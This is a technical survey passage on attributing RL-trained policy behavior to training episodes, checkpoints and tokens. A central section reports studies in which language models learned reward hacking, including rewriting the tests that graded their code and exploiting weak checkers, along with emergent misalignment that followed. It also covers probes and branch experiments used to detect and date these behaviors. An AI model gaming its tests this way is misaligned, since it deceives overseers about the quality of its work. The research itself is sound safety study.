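Liu and colleagues prove that the return target can stand in for true return under certain conditions. Let $\bar\theta$ be the reference policy and $J$ the expected discounted return, suitably scaled. Suppose that the states and actions in the target come from $\bar\theta$'s own distribution and that the advantages are exact. The policy gradient theorem then gives

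$$\nabla f^{\text{return}}(\bar\theta)=\nabla J(\bar\theta).$$

If removing a record shifts the parameters slightly, from $\bar\theta$ to $\bar\theta + \Delta$, the two functions change by the same amount, up to an error of order $\|\Delta\|^2$.

The slope of the return target matches that of the true return only near the reference policy. In the one-parameter example with $\bar\theta=0.5$, the exact advantages are 0.378 for action 1 and −0.622 for action 0, and the return target is $0.235\,\theta$. The true return is $\sigma(\theta)$, which also has a slope of 0.235 at $\theta=0.5$. By $\theta=2$, the true return's slope has fallen to 0.105 as it approaches its upper limit of 1, while the target keeps rising without limit at a slope of 0.235.

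Liu and colleagues use the final policy of the stretch they study as the reference, because the removal changes that policy. Hu and colleagues use the policy at the start of the round, so their gradients match only at the first of the round's 320 updates, and only if the advantages are exact. PPO's limits on policy change probably keep the later mismatch modest. When Liu and colleagues filtered training data on two simulated robots, using the final policy with its own episodes gave higher final returns than using either the starting policy with its own episodes or the final policy with episodes pooled from the whole stretch.

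The advantages are a more serious problem, because Hu and colleagues take them from the same buffer they want to check. At the start of a round, the gradient of the return target is the average of all the records' gradients. A record therefore gets a negative score when its gradient points against that average. Suppose the value function is so wrong that, at $\theta=0.5$, successes get an advantage of 0.5 and failures get 1. The average gradient then points away from action 1, so the successes score about −0.02 and the failures about 0.07, the reverse of what they should.

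Hu and colleagues argue that the average is usually sound even when many individual records are not, because PPO follows that average and usually improves. They also found that the scores could become unreliable when PPO failed to improve, as in one round of a driving task.

### What harmful records have in common

Hu and colleagues examined the records with the most negative return scores in two navigation tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes and earns a reward only at the goal. The 100 lowest-scoring records in round 5 included poor moves with large positive advantages and good moves with negative ones. The pattern was the same in rounds 2 and 10. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only part of an empty room, they picked examples from the 20 lowest-scoring records of round 5. In these examples, the agent was moving away from the goal, but its moves had positive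 advantages.

To measure the errors on FrozenLake, Hu and colleagues compared each record's advantage $\hat A$ with a Monte Carlo estimate $\bar A$, which is the average return after taking the action in that state minus the average return from the state. They could compute these averages because the task has so few states that one buffer contains repeated visits to the same state and action. Many of the lowest-scoring records had advantages of the wrong sign, and their errors $|\bar A-\hat A|$ were also large. The product $\bar A\hat A$ fell as the ranking went from the most helpful records to the most harmful. They describe this rank correlation as strong but don't give its value.

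Part of this result follows from how the score works. In the one-parameter policy, if the target's gradient points in the right direction, a record scores negative exactly when its advantage has the wrong sign. FrozenLake is less simple because all states share one network, so an update in one state can change the policy in others. Still, the return target and the Monte Carlo check came from the same buffer. The finding is good evidence that the scores pick out bad advantage estimates, but it doesn't independently show that those records made the final policy worse.

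If the lowest-scoring records mostly have wrong advantages, a developer might do better to improve the value function than to look for problems in the episodes.

### Three stages in learning an action

With the action target, Hu and colleagues followed how the most helpful records changed as a behavior formed. Their main example comes from Highway, a driving simulation that they trained for 100 rounds. The target was the log-probability of slowing down when close behind another vehicle, and they found three stages:

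1. At first, the top records either showed the car slowing down with a positive advantage or doing something else with a negative one. The traffic situation hardly mattered.
2. Later, the top records followed the same rule but came mostly from situations like the target one, with the car close behind another.
3. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero, and noise largely determined which records came top.

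They measured the shift from the first stage to the second with a quantity called roughness. For each round, they linked records with positive scores to their nearest neighbors and computed

$$\text{roughness}=\frac1W\sum_{(i,j)}w_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j)^2.$$

The sum runs over linked pairs, $u_i$ is a record's score divided by the largest score in the round, and $W$ is the total of the weights. The weight $w_{ij}$ increases with the similarity between the fully trained network's internal representations of the two records. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores. Roughness was high in the first stage, dropped sharply in the second, and stayed low with small fluctuations in the third. The same three stages appeared in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

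The first stage makes sense for a network that does not yet distinguish states well, because making an action more likely in one state also makes it more likely in most others. As the network learns to tell states apart, gradients from unrelated states overlap less. The target itself may explain part of the third stage, because the gradient of an action's log-probability goes to zero as its probability approaches 1. In the one-parameter policy, a success with advantage 1 scores 0.14 when action 1 has probability 0.62, but only 0.0001 when it has probability 0.99.

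Roughness can fall without any clustering. The measure divides scores by the largest one, so if one record scored far above all the others, the rest would be pushed towards zero and roughness would drop. Hu and colleagues' inspection of the top records is therefore an important part of the evidence for the second stage. The third stage matters for debugging because a developer who scored only the last few rounds would probably find nothing, even if the behavior had clear causes in earlier rounds.

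### Adding scores over a whole run

In supervised learning, each example is reused in every pass through the dataset, so TracIn sums its influence over the whole run. An on-policy episode contributes to updates in only one round, so summing over the updates that used it gives a whole-run score equal to the local score.

Developers rarely save the parameters at every step, though, and Garima and colleagues offer a version that needs only occasional checkpoints:

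$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z').$$

The sum over checkpoints assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints. On-policy training breaks this assumption. Garima and colleagues note that the sum can also be read as an example's influence "had it been visited" at each checkpoint, but for an on-policy episode, nearly all of those visits are hypothetical.

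We can score the success from round 1 of the two-round example at every saved value of $\theta$, again with $\theta$ itself as the target. Using the gradient of the log-probability, the score is 0.5 at $\theta=0$, 0.378 at $\theta=0.5$ and 0.294 at $\theta=0.878$. These scores add up to 1.17, but the episode's only real update moved $\theta$ by 0.5, and the whole run moved it by 0.878.

PPO's clipped objective gives a different total, 0.5. The record's stored probability is 0.5, so its ratio is 1.24 at the second checkpoint and 1.41 at the third. Both exceed the limit of 1.2, so clipping removes the record at those checkpoints. The total is right for the wrong reason, because clipping across checkpoints removes a record if later training reinforced its push far enough, but keeps it if later training reversed that push.

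Scores at other checkpoints estimate what would happen if a developer trained an earlier or later policy on the same episode. This could help in choosing stored data, but the scores don't show how the episode affected the run it came from.

Adding the local scores of different episodes is more defensible. With $f^{\text{action}}$ and plain SGD, the scores of all records in all rounds, multiplied by their learning rates and divided by the batch size, add up approximately to the total change in the action's log-probability. Adding only the scores of one prompt's records could show how much of the change came from that prompt. The return scores can't be added this way because their reference policy changes every round, so scores from rounds 3 and 40 refer to different target functions. Neither kind of score gives an early episode credit for the later episodes it made possible.

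### SGD scores for models trained with Adam

TracIn's derivation assumes that the update points along the gradient. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the idealized version also assumes one example per step and no momentum, which is unrealistic. Adam divides each gradient coordinate by its recent size, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a record's gradient is $(3,-1)$ and the target's is $(1,1)$. The dot product is 2, so the record appears helpful. If the recent gradient sizes were 3 and 0.5, Adam would rescale the record's gradient to $(1,-2)$, and the dot product would be −1.

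Hu and colleagues trained policies for five of their six control tasks with SGD. They used Adam for the walking robot and the language model, but scored the records as though they had used SGD. They acknowledge this limitation but report that the approach worked in practice. In the SGD runs, they also scaled down any minibatch gradient with a norm above 0.5, but didn't account for this scaling in the scores.

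Restricting attribution to one round doesn't remove the error from assuming the wrong optimizer. In supervised experiments, Deng and colleagues found that this assumption accounted for a larger share of the total error when the learning rate was low or when few training steps followed the example. Their formulas account for those later steps and TracIn doesn't, so the finding does not transfer directly to local scores.

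For supervised fine-tuning, *LESS* (2024) accounts for Adam by replacing the training example's gradient with the update Adam would make from it. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes it, the method then computes the cosine similarity between that update and the target's gradient at each checkpoint, weighted by the learning rate. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that choosing data this way consistently beat choosing it with SGD scores when the model was trained with Adam.

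The cosine also removes the effect of vector length. A plain dot product grows with the size of a record's gradient, and Nautiyal found that this could explain much of the apparent success of such scores in GRPO.

### What a local score means

Hu and colleagues write that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", which they attribute partly to TracIn but mainly to the policy's effect on the data it later collects. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of gradient dot products, so they start from a leave-one-out effect instead.

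The score has a counterfactual meaning for a single SGD step. If we drop one record from a minibatch and keep the original divisor, the target immediately after the step changes by about $-\eta/b$ times the dot product. With Hu and colleagues' learning rate of $\eta = 0.005$ and batch size of $b = 64$, a dot product of 1 means a change of about 0.00008 in magnitude.

That interpretation becomes less accurate with each later update. After a record is used in the first minibatch, 319 more updates follow in the same round, and each would have been slightly different without that record. A negative score therefore shows that a record pushed against the target when PPO used it, not that the final policy would have been better without it. Hu and colleagues' filter, IIF, relies on the weaker claim that dropping such records tends to help.

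The local score also covers only the policy's objective. The same record trains the value function, which is used to compute advantages in the next round. A record could therefore do most of its damage by distorting the value function, while its local score stays close to zero.

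## Using checkpoints to date when a behavior emerged

Local scores cover one round at a time, so a developer who finds an unwanted behavior in a finished policy has to decide which rounds to score. Saved checkpoints can narrow the choice. If the behavior is rare at step 100 and common at step 150, the episodes in between are the obvious place to start. (Language-model studies usually count training steps. With one update per buffer, a step is the same as a round.)

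Using checkpoints to date when a behavior emerged can greatly shorten the search for the episodes behind it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 GRPO runs that averaged about 257 rollouts per step. In a 400-step run at that rate, a 20-step window contains about 5,100 of the 103,000 rollouts. A gradient score that identifies the right steps but not the right rollouts would add little to what the checkpoints already show.

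### From a whole run to a window

Most recent dating studies concern reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed instead of doing the task. The procedure is the same for other behaviors:

1. Choose a fixed set of test prompts, the probe set, that training never uses.
2. Measure the behavior on those prompts at every saved checkpoint, including the model from before reinforcement learning.
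3. Find the change point with a rule chosen in advance.
4. Measure again at denser checkpoints around that point.
5. Restart training from a checkpoint before the change, alter the data, and see whether the behavior still appears.

The first four steps only establish when the behavior rose. The fifth tests what caused it.

The measurement has to distinguish the behavior from things that resemble it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tracked the gap between the scores from a weak checker and a strict one, and many apparent hacks turned out to be honest solutions with bugs that the weak tests missed.

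The date also depends on the rule used to pick the change point. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a language-model judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a planted feature, such as self-praise. They defined onset as the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of top-scoring answers containing the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The earliest and latest results were 4 steps apart in one run but 142 apart in another, where the behavior grew gradually. It makes little sense to look for one decisive batch when a behavior grows that way.

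Developers also have to choose which checkpoints to measure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) selects a new checkpoint each time the reward has risen by a set amount since the last one selected. This saves computation, but it could skip a period in which the policy replaces honest solutions with hacks that earn the same reward.

If the saved checkpoints are too far apart, the developer has to retrain from the last one before the change. Letting the policy generate new episodes is risky because *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that tiny floating-point differences can grow into large differences in behavior. Retraining on the recorded episodes, which is fixed-log replay with nothing removed, should stay closer to the original run.

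Repeatedly halving the window is efficient but assumes that the behavior appears once and stays. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the tests that graded their code. In the first 10 steps, the models often tried to rewrite the tests but usually failed to gain from it. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25, when they returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. The pattern held across five seeds for both models. Probing for attempted hacks would put the onset at the first step, while probing for successful hacks would put it around step 25.

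### Frequencies, log-probabilities and internal directions

The simplest probe samples responses and counts how many show the behavior. Nautiyal measured his planted trigger response this way, on 20 held-out prompts. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no hits in 20 independent samples is $(1-p)^{20}$, so zero hits is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 14%. This limit falls to 4.6% with 64 samples and 0.3% with 1,000.

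Comparing two checkpoints is harder still, because if the earlier one has no hits in 20 samples, the later one must have at least five for an exact test to find a significant difference at the 5% level. A developer who dates the onset to the first checkpoint with a hit may therefore be mistaking chance variation for a change in the policy.

Log-probabilities avoid this problem when the behavior has a fixed wording. Nautiyal's trigger response was a single nonsense word, so one pass through the model could give the word's probability after each prompt. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% between two checkpoints would add 4.6 to the log-probability, but 20 samples from each checkpoint would almost certainly not include the word.

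Most behaviors have no fixed wording. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on coding exploits, without reinforcement learning, and found only two exploits in about 10,000 samples at the first checkpoint. They tested which early measurements predicted the types of exploit that later exceeded a 10% rate. The trend in the log-probability of example exploits did no better than chance. One likely reason is that the examples contained no reasoning, whereas the model normally reasons before it writes code.

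EleutherAI had more success with importance sampling. They started the model's reasoning with openings that tend to lead to exploits, then weighted each resulting exploit by how likely the model was to write that opening itself. The trend over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated exploits that emerged later from those that didn't, and the first two checkpoints were nearly as predictive (an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the early estimates of the exploit rate were hundreds to a hundred thousand times too low. The test was also easy, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

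A third kind of probe uses the model's internal activations. Researchers average them over examples with some property, subtract the average over examples without it, and use the difference as a direction. Projecting new activations onto that direction gives a score. Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of everyday sentences unrelated to coding. It separated hacking rollouts from others with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as verbosity. Its average score rose with the hacking rate.

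Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found internal signals that rose well before the behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with exploitable tests, and at each checkpoint they asked the model about the same set of solutions:

| What the model could assess | Internal direction rises | Answers to direct questions rise |
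|---|---|---|
| Whether a solution is correct | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Whether the tests would accept it | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| How an exploit would work | Step 96 | Step 103 |

Sustained hacking began only at about step 164, when the hacking rate had reached 25% at two consecutive evaluations. Removing all three directions from the trained model's activations lowered that rate by 26 percentage points, so the directions contributed to the hacking.

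Beigi and colleagues built the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, so the method suits an investigation after the fact but not a live warning. The thresholds also apply to different scales, so exactly how far the signals precede the behavior is partly arbitrary. A model can learn to recognize an exploit without using it, so I expect a rise in such a direction to show when hacking became easier to learn, which may be well before the updates that made it common.

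### When hacking and misalignment appeared

The rubric-based runs of Wang, Hao and colleagues show how widely onset can vary with one model and one algorithm:

| Task and planted preference | Onset step | Range over 12 rules | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health advice, wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following, wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
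| Instruction following, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health advice, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones over the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Two other combinations of task and preference never produced hacking.

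The same study tested whether an AI agent could date the onset from the training logs alone, without seeing which part of the reward was the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrowed the range of steps in which it could have begun. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the gradual format run. Simpler monitors that judged sampled steps separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

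In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle whose tests the model could edit. They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% happened to contain hacks. Hacking was near zero when reinforcement learning began but appeared within 100 steps in the models that learned it. It peaked at 80% to 90% during training in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and stayed near zero throughout in Llama-3.1-8B.

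Broader misalignment is harder to date. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to hack production coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In one version of the experiment, the models were first trained on documents describing the hacks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the experiments with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They say Anthropic saw no rise in misalignment from the documents alone, which would date the rise to the reinforcement learning stage. But in their reproduction, the documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models.

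Without that measurement, a developer could wrongly attribute all of the final misalignment to episodes. Final misalignment rates averaged 12.8% and 10.0% across the tests in two runs of Olmo 7B, and 6.3% and 5.7% in two runs of Olmo 32B. The 7B control run, in which hacks were impossible, also drifted towards misalignment. Golechha and colleagues give misalignment results at every checkpoint for only one run, so there is little evidence on whether misalignment usually rises with hacking or after it. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, hacking and misalignment rose within about five steps of each other.

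Dates from single runs are also noisy. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. When Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used the median onset of five runs to predict that of five more runs with the same settings, the average error was 24%. A higher initial hacking rate did not necessarily mean an earlier onset, but sampling more rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier.

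### Why the visible onset can come late

A rare behavior has to appear in a rollout before training can reward it. Early updates may take it from almost never appearing to appearing occasionally, but a frequency probe does not detect this change.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured the delay by secretly rewarding Llama-3.2-1B for using a particular word in stories about a forest. A word that initially appeared in 7.81% of stories took 11 steps to reach 50%, one that started at 1.56% took 18, and one that started at 0.31% took 45. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, was still below 50% after 100 steps, at 47.7%. These starting frequencies are all multiples of 1/640, so the lowest probably reflects one occurrence in 640 samples. With 128 rollouts per step, "Tuesday" would at first have appeared about once every five steps.

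Suppose only the rare action in the two-action policy earns a reward. Under the plain policy gradient, the average update to its log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is tiny when $p$ is tiny. With small steps, about 99% of the training needed to raise the rate from 0.1% to 50% takes place before it reaches 14%, the highest rate still plausible after zero hits in 20 samples. GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages, which makes the average update proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups, but about 93% of the training still takes place before that point. Most of the updates that made the behavior common could therefore come before a 20-sample probe reliably detects it.

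The early episodes that contribute to hacking may not look like hacking. In the rubric-based runs, features that were more common in good answers during the first 60 steps tended to take over earlier. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforced these features along with the good answers that contained them. If so, some of the earliest causes of the hacking were honest answers that happened to include a favored phrase. Six runs are too few to establish this, and the feature with the highest odds ratio was only the third to take over.

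Failures at the real task can also make hacking emerge sooner. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, successful hacking returned sooner. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the same hidden bonus took between 38 and 77 steps to reach 50% depending on how the visible task was scored, and was fastest when that task was almost impossible. A developer who examined only the hacking episodes would miss this part of the explanation.

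The cause can even come before the run. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout. Searching the first 100 steps of the original run would have found episodes that amplified the behavior, but not the fine-tuning examples that introduced it.

### Branching from a checkpoint

A developer can test a suspected cause by restarting training from a checkpoint before the change and altering what follows. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to do this in pretraining by loading the weights and optimizer state, editing the later data batches, retraining, and comparing the result with the original model. In on-policy training, the altered policy also generates its own later episodes, so branching from a checkpoint is resampled retraining that begins partway through the run. It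 takes less computation than starting over, but it can only test causes that come after the branch point. If the behavior still appears, the developer has to try an earlier checkpoint or remove more episodes.

Removing the suspicious episodes once may have little effect, because the policy can generate similar ones in the next round and receive the same reward. Running a branch that withholds the reward for the behavior throughout the window is more informative. If the original reward then returns, the behavior may only be delayed, so it is better to compare branches by time of onset than by final rate.

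Beigi and colleagues ran a branch of this kind from about step 180, when the hacking rate was already 40%. They switched to a reward based on the complete tests, and hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the exploitable reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run. The earlier training was clearly still affecting the policy, even though the hacking rate had fallen to 3%. Because the branch started after hacking had begun, it shows what sustained the hacking and how easily it returned, but not which episodes first produced it.

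Each version of a branch needs several continuations. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* restored a complete training state at step 150, kept the prompt order, and changed only the randomness of later rollouts. By step 300, the rate at which the model disclosed its failures ranged from 11% to 88% across ten continuations. This was the widest range in eight such tests, which had a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At that median, a developer would need about 17 continuations per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, or about six for a difference of 20.

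Continuations with unaltered data are useful on their own because they show when the outcome became settled. If continuations from step 150 end with very different behavior, the episodes before step 150 did not determine the final behavior, whatever the probes showed at that checkpoint. If nearly all of them develop the behavior, the decisive influences probably came before step 150, even if the policy does not yet show the behavior at that point.

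## Which tokens in an episode changed the behavior

Developers can use checkpoints to narrow a search to a range of training steps, and gradient scores to rank the responses in that range. But a response may be thousands of tokens long, so a developer reading the top-ranked ones will still want to know which tokens changed the policy's behavior.

### From a response to its tokens

For a language model, each action is a token, so the policy gradient for one response has one term per token. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, start from this form:

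$$g=\sum_tA_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If $u$ is the gradient of the target function, the response's first-order influence score is

$$u^\top g=\sum_tA_t\;u^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Each term is one token's score, and the token scores add up exactly to the response's score. This remains true with PPO's clipping because it acts on each token separately and sets a clipped token's term to zero.

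Once $u$ is known, scoring every token in a response takes only two forward passes. The dot product is the rate at which a token's log-probability changes as the parameters move along $u$, so a developer can run the response through the model, move the parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ along $u$, run the response through again, and divide each token's change in log-probability by $\epsilon$.

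### Earning the reward and changing the policy

A token can matter because choosing it changed the chance of success, or because its update changed a later behavior. The true advantage measures the first effect, and the token score estimates the second.

Suppose a policy opens its answer with "Certainly" or "Sure" and then solves the problem by method A or method B. One parameter controls the opening and another controls the method, and the two options in each case are equally likely. Only method A gives the right answer. Half the responses in a group succeed, so GRPO gives every token of a successful response an advantage of 1. The target function is the log-probability of opening with "Certainly".

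| Token in a successful response | True advantage | GRPO advantage | Score for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Method A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The token "Certainly" did not contribute to the reward, but its update accounts for all of the change in the target. GRPO gives the two tokens the same advantage because it compares only whole responses.

The push on "Certainly" averages out over many groups, since the word also appears in half the failures, but it may not average out in a single group. With two successes and two failures, there is a one in 16 chance that both successes open with "Certainly" and both failures with "Sure". The update then favors "Certainly" as strongly as it favors method A. An explanation of one particular run has to account for such coincidences.

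An irrelevant phrase can also become more common even if the updates on its own tokens average to zero. If the policy tends to write the phrase after choosing method A, updates that make the method A token more likely also make the phrase more common. A target function that measures the phrase's log-probability after a fixed opening would not detect this effect.

Tokens with the same advantage can also get different updates. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient on the sampled token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is proportional to $A_t(1-\pi_t)$, where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\pi_t$ is the token's probability. With the same advantage, a token with probability 0.5 gets 500 times the gradient of a token with probability 0.999.

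### Estimating value in the middle of a response

VinePPO replaces the shared advantage with a separate estimate for each reasoning step. It feeds the partial response back to the policy, samples nine continuations, and uses their average reward as the value of that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If the policy would succeed 30% of the time before a step and 90% after it, the step's advantage is 0.6. In the example above, "Certainly" would have an advantage of zero on average, so the attribution would exclude it.

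Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in solutions to competition problems had little or no advantage, and that for most of training, PPO's value network was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Their method, VinePPO, reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on two sets of math problems with two models. Its iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the total time.

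These estimates work better for training than for explaining a single response. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 0.17 for an average of nine continuations and about 0.24 for the difference between two such averages. Training averages this noise over many responses. To measure the value at particular steps, Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations, which reduces the standard error of each value to about 0.03. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, cautions that feeding text back to a model may not restore its exact internal state, so these values do not necessarily measure the effects of an intervention.

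*Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra continuations. Its method, SC-GRPO, puts one of the policy's own correct solutions in the prompt and measures how much this shifts each next-token distribution in the other responses, using the KL divergence $D_t$. It multiplies each token's GRPO update by $D_t/(D_t+c)$, where $c$ is usually the 75th percentile of the shifts. The reward still sets the direction of the update. Across five math, coding and agent benchmarks, SC-GRPO averaged 47.4%, compared with 39.4% for GRPO.

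A large shift shows that seeing a solution changes the prediction, but not that the token led to the reward. The gain may also depend on the model. In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained SC-GRPO on a base model, where the shifts were weaker, and SC-GRPO scored about the same as GRPO. They had to write their own prompt template, so this was not an exact replication.

Formal proofs allow a different approach, because the proof assistant Lean checks each command, or tactic, in a proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give every tactic in a successful proof a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1. They subtract the group's success rate from these rewards and add the result to the GRPO advantage at each tactic's first token, which usually names the proof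 strategy. With 64 attempts per problem, their model solved 59.2% of the MiniF2F benchmark, up from 56.7% before this training. GRPO alone gained about half as much. On a second benchmark, ProofNet, neither method improved on the starting model at 64 attempts.

The Lean rewards distinguish only weakly between tactics. If half the group succeeds, a sound tactic in a failed proof gets −0.55 and a faulty one −0.60, while an unnecessary tactic in a successful proof gets the full 0.5. When Kim and Yun gave sound and faulty tactics the same penalty, the MiniF2F score was still 58.7%. Which of a tactic's tokens received the credit seems to have mattered more, since spreading it over all of them gave 57.8%.

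### The high-entropy minority

The best-known result about tokens in RLVR uses no value estimates at all. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, rank tokens by entropy,

$$H_t=-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t),$$

which is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and grows as it becomes less certain. In responses from Qwen3-8B to competition problems, about half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions.

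They then trained three base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but kept the updates only for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14B model, and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8B model. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens made it substantially worse.

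Training on only the high-entropy tokens is resampled retraining, as defined earlier, with a whole class of token updates removed throughout the run. It is stronger evidence than a gradient score, but matching full training with 20% of the tokens doesn't by itself show that those tokens are special. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base trained on a random 20% of tokens kept 97.8% of the full-training score. The gradient from a random sample points in roughly the same direction as the full gradient, only with more noise. In the paper's main comparison, high-entropy tokens alone matched full training on average (34.35% against 34.39%) but scored 1.8% instead of 5.8% on AIME, the hardest benchmark. The poor result from the remaining 80% is better evidence that high-entropy tokens matter, as are the gains on the larger models, which redundancy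 wouldn't explain.

Zhao and colleagues found that the result also depends on how the ranking is done. All of these runs started from Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Tokens kept | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 83.0% | 24.4% | 17.7% |
| Top 20% across the batch | 74.1% | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Top 20% within each response | 82.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| Top 20%, using the released script of Wang, Yu and colleagues | 82.7% | 30.2% | 23.6% |

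Ranking tokens across the batch keeps most of the tokens in long, uncertain and mostly wrong responses and drops most of the tokens in short, confident and correct ones. Some of the apparent effect of token choice may therefore come from which responses the policy learns from. Each row is a single run, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, so small differences are weak evidence.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the choice of token at a given position affects a response's chance of success. They tried several next tokens, continued from each, and computed the variance of the success probability across the choices. They prove that, for a prompt with success rate $V$, the sum of these variances along a response is $V(1-V)$ on average. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, this average is 0.25, however long the responses are. In the untrained base model, the top 20%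 of tokens by entropy accounted for 68% of the total in correct responses and 63% in wrong ones, so about a third came from the other 80% of tokens.

He et al. prove that the information a token carries about the reward can't exceed the token's entropy. It can be far lower, though. For example, a policy may be quite unsure whether to write "so" or "thus" when the choice makes no difference.

Selecting tokens by entropy could discard the important updates for rare behaviors. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, and samples the second. The entropy is only 0.056, far below the cutoff of 0.672, but the factor $1-\pi_t$ is 0.99, so a reward would reinforce the rare token almost as strongly as possible. The high-entropy experiments measured how well models solve problems, mostly in math, and I wouldn't assume that the same tokens matter when a model learns an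 unwanted habit.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared next-token distributions before and after RLVR on the same text. More than 83% of positions barely changed under DAPO, and more than 98% under a more conservative method. The positions that changed under DAPO included some where the base model had been nearly certain. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's responses recovered the gain in accuracy. The comparison shows where the trained policy behaves differently, but the updates that caused a change at one position may have come from quite different tokens.

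### How one token gets lost in a long response

Whole-response scores can hide a token with a strong influence. Suppose a response has 400 tokens whose gradients are orthogonal and all have length $a$. One token's gradient has a cosine of 0.25 with the target's gradient, and the others have no component in that direction. The response's gradient then has length $a\sqrt{400}=20a$, and its cosine with the target is

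$$\frac{0.25\,a}{20\,a}=0.0125.$$

In general, the cosine falls with the square root of the number of tokens. Averaging instead of summing doesn't change the cosine, because it divides the dot product and the vector's length by the same number.

A plain dot product avoids this division, but the other tokens rarely contribute exactly zero. If their cosines with the target scatter around zero with a typical size of 0.0125, the sum of 399 of them is typically about 0.25, positive or negative, which is as large as the contribution of the token that matters. Scoring tokens separately avoids both problems, so it helps to examine the trigger tokens on their own in Nautiyal's planted-behavior test.

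Real gradients are neither orthogonal nor equal in size. Tokens the policy was nearly certain to produce contribute very little, so if only 80 of the 400 had sizable gradients, the cosine would be about 0.028. Shared directions can make dilution worse, and the cosine would fall to about 0.0006 if the 399 irrelevant gradients all pointed the same way. Measurements by Li and colleagues provide a rough check on the assumption of orthogonal, equal-sized gradients. If it held, any fifth of the tokens would have a cosine of 0.45 with the full gradient, but early in training they measured about 0.7 for the fifth whose attention was concentrated on the fewest earlier positions.

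### Interactions and later sampling

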